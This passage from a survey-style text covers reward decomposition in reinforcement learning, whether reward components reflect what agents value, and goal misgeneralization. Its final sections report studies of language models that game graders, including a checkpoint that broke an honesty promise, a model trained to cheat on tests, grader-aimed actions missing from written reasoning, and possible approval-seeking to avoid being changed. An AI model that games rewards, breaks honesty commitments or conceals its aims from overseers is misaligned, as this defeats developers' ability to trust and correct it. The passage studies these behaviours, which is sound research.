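On its own, this formula would reward enormous transfers. For the robot at the depot, J is the sum of the sizes of the two RDX entries, so the transfer of 100.9 would score 199.8. Grimm and Singh avoid this by having their network output only *shares*. In each state, every component receives a fraction of the reward actually paid there, and the fractions add up to 1. If the robot's designer never splits an item, the score is 2.0 with the toll under travel, 4.0 with the toll under delivery and 5.8 with the toll on its own. The criterion of few state variables picked the grouping that scores worst here. (The robot is only an illustration, since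 Grimm and Singh's own experiments use rewards between 0 and 1.)

The first test of the method used a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, a successful run gave each corner its own component. With three, the top two corners shared a component and the bottom two each had their own. With two, the method divided the grid into halves. Because the grid is symmetrical, dividing it into left and right halves must get the same score as dividing it into top and bottom halves.

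Training could also fail to separate the rewards. Grimm and Singh show three runs with four components each, chosen to illustrate the problem. One run put all four corners into a single component, another put three corners together and the fourth on its own, and only the last separated them all. They found that putting extra weight on the weakest component made such failures much rarer. The best of the three runs also had the highest score. For their main experiments, they made four decompositions each time and kept the one with the highest score.

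In the Atari games Pacman, Seaquest and Assault, the learned components mostly gave reward in different regions of the screen. Grimm and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, the best decomposition assigns each reward entirely to one component. The learned decompositions came close, scoring between 0.94 and 0.995 on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is no splitting.

They also compared their method with independently controllable factors, an earlier method that looks for features of the state that an agent can change one at a time, without using the reward. On the grid, the earlier method learned four policies that each moved in one fixed direction, while theirs learned policies that each headed for a corner. So two reasonable definitions of separate control led to quite different divisions of the same grid.

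### Learning components that favour different actions

Grimm and Singh's method has to restart the environment from chosen states, which is often impossible. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lin, Zhao and colleagues avoid these restarts by learning a probability distribution of future reward for each component. They combine these distributions as though the components were independent and train the result to match the total reward.

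The method's extra constraint uses the best action for each component. For every pair of components, it compares the total reward the agent expects after each of the two actions, and training pushes these predictions apart. If the components were identical halves of the reward, they would favour the same action and the two predictions would match.

In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots sharks, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. When the reward was split into two components, one accounted for most of the reward near the surface, where the submarine delivers divers, and the other for most of the reward from sharks. An agent that followed only the shark component attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. The agent that used all the components learned faster than Rainbow, a strong single-value method, on six Atari games. Three components worked better than two in some games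 and about as well or slightly worse in others, so these results don't establish how many components are best.

In this method, Lin and colleagues calculate each component reward from the learned values instead of learning it directly. They subtract the component's discounted next value from its current value, the same calculation that turned an arbitrary G into a transfer g. They acknowledge that the component rewards are arbitrary, because the agent observes only the total reward.

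### Learning components that need different information

A year later, *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the policy-based criterion with one based on state variables. In the paper's test problem, an agent gains 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for hitting a moving monster. The treasure reward depends on the positions of the agent and the treasure, while the monster penalty depends on the positions of the agent and the monster.

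For each component, RD2 learns a mask that selects the information the component may use. Training makes the components add up to the reward, keeps the masks small, and pushes them to select different information. In the ideal version, no component's variables can be a subset of another's. This rules out equal halves, an empty component, and a split in which one component depends only on the agent's position.

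The rule still allows more than one division. Any function f of the agent's position can be added to the treasure component and subtracted from the monster component. Both components already use the agent's position, so the masks stay the same and the new division is just as good by RD2's definition. If every combination of positions can occur, valid divisions can differ only in this way, apart from swapping the components. This is because the difference between two valid treasure components can't depend on the monster, and it must equal a difference between monster components, which can't depend on the treasure. It can therefore depend only on the agent's position and action. But f rarely has the potential-based form, so adding it can change the explanations.

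In the experiment, RD2 found the right masks and came close to the true components. These are the published examples:

| True treasure reward | Learned | True monster reward | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.85 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0 | −0.14 | −2 | −1.86 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1.92 | −2 | −1.84 |

In the last row, the agent reaches the treasure and hits the monster at the same time, so the total reward is zero, yet RD2 still detects both events. The errors have opposite signs in every row and mostly cancel in the total, as they would if training had shifted a small amount of reward between the components. The errors are small here, but the definition doesn't limit their size.

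The division was rougher in Atari games. In Lin and colleagues' Gopher results, one component responds mainly to filling holes and another mainly to catching a gopher. In their two examples of a catch, each worth 0.8, the hole component received 0.21 and 0.24, more than a quarter of the reward. Agents trained with RD2 still learned considerably faster than Rainbow and the 2019 method.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *RD2* (2020) objected that the method doesn't account for how the environment behaves. If the agent could never reach the treasure without hitting the monster, RD2 could still separate the two rewards because they depend on different variables. Grimm and Singh's criterion would count against that division, since no policy could collect the treasure reward alone.

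### Do different runs find the same components?

Nothing so far shows that separate training runs learn the same division. Grimm and Singh's three runs ended with different divisions, and they kept only the best of four, which hides any variation among the rest. The 2019 and 2020 papers by Lin and colleagues average game scores over three runs but don't report whether those runs learned the same components. One NeurIPS reviewer said it was unclear how sensitive RD2 is to its starting conditions. Another asked what would happen if it had more components than the game has sources of reward.

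Different methods are hard to compare even on the same game. In Seaquest, Grimm and Singh's components correspond to regions of the screen, while Lin and colleagues describe theirs as sharks and divers. These could be nearly the same division, because the submarine delivers divers at the surface and shoots sharks below it. A fair comparison would first have to match the components, since their order is arbitrary. It should then compare RDX entries rather than component rewards, because two runs whose rewards differ only by a potential-based transfer have the same RDX entries.

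Researchers also have no agreed hand-made division to check a learned one against. In the driving game UpNDown, Lin and colleagues' RD2 method learned one component for flags and one for jumping on other cars. Zhang and colleagues divided the same game by hand into three, adding a small reward for staying alive. The two papers also differ on which event has the larger reward. Lin and colleagues list 3 for a flag and 2 for a car, while Zhang and colleagues list 100 for a flag and 400 for a car.

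More recent work has mostly avoided the problem. In principle, the masks in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* can also learn the component rewards if the components' predictions are trained to add up to the total. But the researchers trained their component values with known components and left learning the division and the policy together for future work. They were concerned that a poor division would hold back the policy, and that a poor policy would then produce data of little use for improving the division. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha (2026) divide a language-model agent's reward among a list of subtasks fixed in advance, so that training can credit each skill separately.

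## Do the components match what the agent values for its own sake?

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide a reward, the components would describe only what is rewarded. The designer may want something else, and the trained agent may pursue a third thing. The delivery robot's designer wants customers to get their parcels. The delivery component gives a reward of 10 when a sensor detects a parcel on a doorstep. Suppose that every customer in training had a red door, and that the robot has learned to head for red doors. These three goals would be indistinguishable on the training routes. But a parcel left on the wrong doorstep still earns 10, even though the customer doesn't get it. And if a customer with a blue door lives next to a neighbour with a red one, the robot may deliver the parcel to the neighbour.

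Something has *terminal value* for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent values it for what it leads to. These terms need not imply that a program has feelings. A workable test for terminal value is whether the agent would keep pursuing the thing if it led to nothing else.

### Ends and means within a component value

A component value can't be a terminal value as it stands, because it rates an action by everything that follows. The Bellman equation separates the two parts:

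$$Q_i(s,a)=\underbrace{R_i(s,a)}_{\text{what the action brings at once}}+\;\underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\right]}_{\text{what it leads to}}$$

When the robot sets out on the long route, its delivery value is 8.1, but the first step delivers nothing, so all 8.1 is instrumental. The travel value of −1.9 is −1 for the first step plus −0.9 for the next. So if anything in the mathematics is a terminal value, it is the component reward Rᵢ multiplied by its weight.

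Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, gives a more general version of this subtraction. It starts from a graph of causes and effects and a utility function u. The value that x adds once y is given is

$$u(x\mid y)=u(x,y)-u(y)$$

If y stands for the direct effects of x, subtracting the value of y from the value of x and y together gives the value x has apart from its effects. Vassend's example is an antibiotic, which can relieve a patient's symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction. Suppose a doctor rates relief without a reaction at 8, and also rates the antibiotic together with that outcome at 8. The antibiotic then adds 8 − 8 = 0, so its value is entirely instrumental. If it tastes so bad that the second rating drops to 7.5, it has a small negative value of its own.

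For a chain of states in time, Vassend derives a recursion like the Bellman equation, in which each state's own value serves as a reward. If that value depends on what comes next, the formula still applies, but no ordinary reward for the state can express the result. For example, the effort of training for a race may seem worthwhile only to someone who later finishes it.

The account is usable as a definition because it specifies exactly what to hold fixed when asking whether an agent values something apart from its effects. But the answer depends on the graph. If the doctor's graph left out symptom relief, the antibiotic would seem to have a value of its own. The account also takes the utility function as given, and Vassend offers it as a constraint on what an agent's utilities should look like, not as a way to discover them. If an engineer uses a component value as the utility, the subtraction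 returns the component reward that the designer wrote. Learning what a trained network values therefore requires some other way of finding its utilities.

### Heads that stay in use after training

One argument for treating the components as ends built into the agent is that the agent still uses their values after training. Van Seijen and colleagues contrast HRA with *options*, which are ready-made stretches of behaviour such as "go to the door". An agent can train an option with a reward specific to that option, but the reward has no role afterwards. A higher-level agent treats the finished option as one more action and judges it by a different reward. In HRA, the aggregator adds up the heads' values every time it picks an action.

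This shows that the heads influence the agent's choices, but not that the agent values each component for its own sake. The heads output component values, which mix ends and means. Their influence also depends on the weights. If an engineer multiplies a component's weight by −1, the agent starts to avoid what it used to seek, even though the head's predictions are the same as just before the change. If the weight is zero, the head can keep predicting, like one of Horde's demons, without affecting the agent's behavior.

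MacGlashan and colleagues suggest a different reading when they warn that value estimates "represent an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". On this view, a component value is like a belief about how much of something is coming, and the weighted component reward is closer to a desire. The HRA lander that assigned positive values to a speed penalty had made a bad prediction, so we shouldn't conclude that it had come to value speeding for its own sake. While it lasted, though, the error could affect the lander's behavior just as an end would. More experience under the same reward should correct a false prediction but leave an end in place.

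Treating each value head as a belief fits the mathematics better than treating it as something the agent values for its own sake. The component rewards could still be what the agent values for its own sake, but some of them are only means for the designer. In the walking tasks, MacGlashan and colleagues list a shaping reward that discourages head movement. The designer wants a still head only because it helps the robot walk, yet a point lost for head movement counts exactly as much to the agent as a point gained for moving forward. The same is true in Lunar Lander, where shaping rewards dominate most decisions.

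Whether a shaping reward becomes an end depends on its form. Suppose an agent gets 10 for opening a chest, which takes a key, and the designer adds 1 for each key it picks up. If the agent is then moved to a room with keys but no chests, it will still collect the keys even after its values adapt to the change, because each one is worth 1. Under this reward, keys are an end for the agent, regardless of what the designer intended.

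The designer could instead use potential-based shaping, with a potential Φ equal to the number of keys the agent holds. Without discounting, the agent gains 1 when it picks up a key and loses 1 when it uses the key or the episode ends. If the agent starts with no keys, these shaping rewards add up to zero. With discounting, their discounted sum is also zero if each reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A useless key is then worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to fetch it once its values have adapted. Potential-based shaping can therefore guide an agent towards a means without making the agent value it for its own sake, at least if the agent has learned its values correctly.

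### Reward sizes and priorities

In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Septon and colleagues, a larger reward for an item didn't always mean a higher priority. The researchers trained three agents with different weights on the same components. For each one, the table gives the researchers' ranking and the weighted reward for one item of each kind, leaving out the penalty for dying.

| Agent | Ordinary pill | Power pill | First blue ghost | Inferred priorities |
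|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 | 5 | 20 | Ordinary pills, then power pills, then ghosts |
| Power Pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | Power pills, then the other two equally |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | Ghosts, then ordinary pills, then power pills |

The Power Pill agent gets 20 times as much reward for a ghost as for an ordinary pill, but the researchers ranked the two equally. The Blue Ghost agent gets five times as much reward for a power pill as for an ordinary pill, but the researchers ranked ordinary pills above power pills.

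These rankings don't show that the agents had ends other than their rewards, since they also reflect how many items of each kind the maze contains. Someone who spends more on bread than on wine in a year doesn't necessarily value a loaf more than a bottle. This is a reason not to infer an agent's ends from its Q-values or how it spends its time.

### What behaviour can settle

Another position is that an agent's behaviour reveals at most its composite reward, so no division into components is a fact about the agent. The composite reward is itself ambiguous. Suppose both of the robot's routes pass through the customer's street, one step before the door. The designer could pay for the delivery, as before, or pay 9 for reaching the street and nothing for the delivery, with a penalty of 10 for ending the trip on the street without delivering:

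| | Short route, step by step | Value | Long route, step by step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for delivery | −3, 10 | 6 | −1, −1, 10 | 6.2 |
| Payment for reaching the street | −3 + 9 = 6, 0 | 6 | −1, −1 + 9 = 8, 0 | 6.2 |

The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping, with a potential of 10 on the street and zero elsewhere. For this to be exact, the second reward must also subtract 1 for each step the robot waits on the street. Both rewards lead to the same best policy, even if the roads change, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But the robot seems to value delivery for its own sake under the first reward, and reaching the street and not abandoning a parcel there under the second.

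This ambiguity remains even if an observer knows the exact probability of every action of a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which usually takes the best action and takes worse ones less often the worse they are. These probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that they determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes that leave its average over next states the same. An agent that always acts optimally reveals less, because the observer learns which actions are best but not by how much.

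Moving reward between components doesn't change the composite reward, so we can infer even less from behaviour about how the reward is divided. An engineer can still read the division from the network's heads, so it is a fact about how the agent computes its choices. With the overall-greedy target, the division makes no difference to what a fully trained agent does. It does affect what an HRA agent does, but only because of how HRA does its calculations. When the HRA agent waits in the two-goal problem, nobody would infer that it values waiting.

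Some ambiguities matter more than others. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites Amin and Singh's distinction between two kinds. In *representational* ambiguity, two rewards rank all policies the same way, as when one is twice the other. In *experimental* ambiguity, two rewards both explain everything the agent has done so far, but would make it act differently in some other situation. The payment for reaching the street is a representational ambiguity, because no new road would reveal it. The red doors are an experimental ambiguity, because a single customer with a blue door would resolve it.

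### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues produced several ambiguous cases in experiments. They trained agents with PPO on simple video games with randomly generated levels, then tested them, without further training, on levels with one change. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent still acts competently but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

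| Game | What the reward paid for in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
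| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Keys and Chests bears most directly on means and ends. The agent received a reward only for opening a chest, never for picking up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys had no use, but the agent still fetched them, even though the detours delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means to open chests, without any shaping reward for collecting them.

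More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent found coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, though, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a cue until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

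None of these agents had separate component values, but the results suggest that the labels on reward bars can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's critic estimated much higher future reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The coin was the only source of reward in the game, so a designer would have labelled this estimate "coin", although "end of the level" would have been more accurate.

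The critic's value estimates didn't match the agent's behaviour either. In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the rewarded coin usually was in training. If the actor's goal had been to reach that spot, the agent would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there.

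### Reward as a cause rather than a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should expect such results, because changing an agent with reward does not make reward its goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations came before it, such as those for spotting and grabbing trash. If the robot later works out that the button changes it, its training still gives it no reason to seize the button, because thoughts about the button never led to a reward.

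Turner argues that selecting for agents that collect a lot of reward needn't produce agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the environment, training that favors getting the reward also favors reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet it didn't produce animals whose main aim is to spread their genes.

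Turner argues mainly against the idea that the agent values the reward signal itself. The argument also casts doubt on the idea that the agent values what each component rewards, such as coins or deliveries. In the example, though, the robot does learn to seek putting trash away, which is what the designer rewarded. The second idea fails only when there is an accidental correlation, like the one between the coin and the wall. Component labels can therefore correctly describe what an agent values for its own sake, but the designer needs evidence beyond the reward function to know whether they do.

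How much the argument undermines component values depends on whether the agent uses them to choose actions. A later note on the essay limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. By contrast, the convergence theorems for the overall-greedy target guarantee that an agent's choices follow the component rewards if it stores its values in tables and explores enough. Turner accepts such theorems but points out that no real-world agent could try everything, since some actions would destroy it. A neural network that acts on the sum of its heads still picks the action with the highest predicted reward, but in a new situation the prediction may rest on the wrong cue.

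In PPO, the critic only helps train the actor, and a designer can discard it after training, even if it has one branch per component, as in AHRS. The component values can help explain how training shaped the policy, but they can't establish what the finished policy pursues, as the agent that ran through the wall shows. The reward is also absent after training. As *two notions of a goal* notes, an agent whose training has stopped only optimises its actions, whereas people keep learning as they act.

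Turner also mentions evidence that agents may value reward itself. Humans probably learn in a similar way, and most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. Turner predicts that agents will value reward too, but only weakly. He leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model that already has a great deal of knowledge, which can include facts about rewards and how AI systems are trained.

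### Language models that follow their graders

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked how far a language model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call this tendency *reward-seeking*. Ordinary tests can't detect it when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing.

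The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards behaviour A while the developer prefers B. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies do A:

$$P(A\mid \text{grader rewards }A,\ \text{developer prefers }B)-P(A\mid \text{grader rewards }B,\ \text{developer prefers }A)$$

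A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Changing one belief at a time had not worked. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. To check the two-sided method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

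They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

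The late version broke its promise almost as often before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. Højmark and colleagues take this as some evidence that the late version's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. On 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, the model also sided with the grader more often on average as training went on, though the trend varied by test. Its preferences between users and other authorities changed comparatively little. In an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

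These results count against a strong reading of Turner's position, on which thoughts about reward have little effect on what trained agents do. They don't refute the claim that agents rarely value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself.

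Component labels can also mislead when an agent is reward-seeking. Suppose a developer rewards a language model for correct answers, the right format and short responses, but the model pursues whatever it believes the grader scores. The model then values all three only as means to a good score, and would drop any of them if it learned that the grader no longer counted it. Even a complete and accurate list of the reward components would omit the good score, which is what the model pursues throughout.

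### Tests that could tell ends from means

The easiest test is to change a component's weight while the agent is running, but a designer often learns little from it. If the agent acts on the weighted sum of its heads, a new weight changes the sum by construction. The designer can see which components currently drive a choice, but not which ones the agent values for their own sake. The test is more informative for an agent like that of Nauman and colleagues, whose policy takes the weights as an input. If the designer cuts the weight on coins to a quarter and the agent still sacrifices as much of everything else to reach the end of the level, the coin component probably doesn't control that behaviour.

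A more direct test is to make a means useless while leaving the end in place. Keys and Chests comes close, because the surplus keys open nothing. An agent that collects useless keys may value them for their own sake, or it may not have noticed that it has enough. To rule out the second explanation, the designer has to give the agent experience of the new situation. If that experience includes rewards, further training may change what the agent values as well as what it believes. The designer can avoid this by letting the agent learn from the new levels without any reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that did so in levels where the coin had moved, and reports that it pursued the coin correctly. That agent used an algorithm designed to generalise in this way, so an ordinary agent might not do the same.

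A designer can also build environments in which each possible end would lead the agent to act differently. Each environment distinguishes only the ends its designer thought to compare. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't pursuing coins, but showing that it wasn't heading for the wall either required a wall it could pass through. The agent must not be trained during the test, since including even a small share of such levels in training can change what it pursues. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* suggests combining data from several environments to narrow down the reward. It also warns that a reward inferred in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different results.

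Interventions inside the network can test whether a suspected end affects the agent's choices. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had contributed to both. Reading the model's written reasoning is less reliable. In Højmark and colleagues' own targeted tests, the two o3 versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took at least some of those actions without mentioning a grader.

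Convincing a model that the grader's verdict will have no effect on its training, its use or anything else could distinguish the two kinds of reward-seeking. A model that seeks approval as a means should then stop, while one that seeks it as an end should continue. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the first model has no reason to satisfy a grader that can't affect the outcomes it cares about. Telling the model this in a prompt probably wouldn't work, since models sometimes recognise such set-ups. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Invented documents like those used in the honesty experiment would instil the belief better, provided that the model accepts it and doesn't suspect that a grader might be scoring its behaviour in the new situation too.
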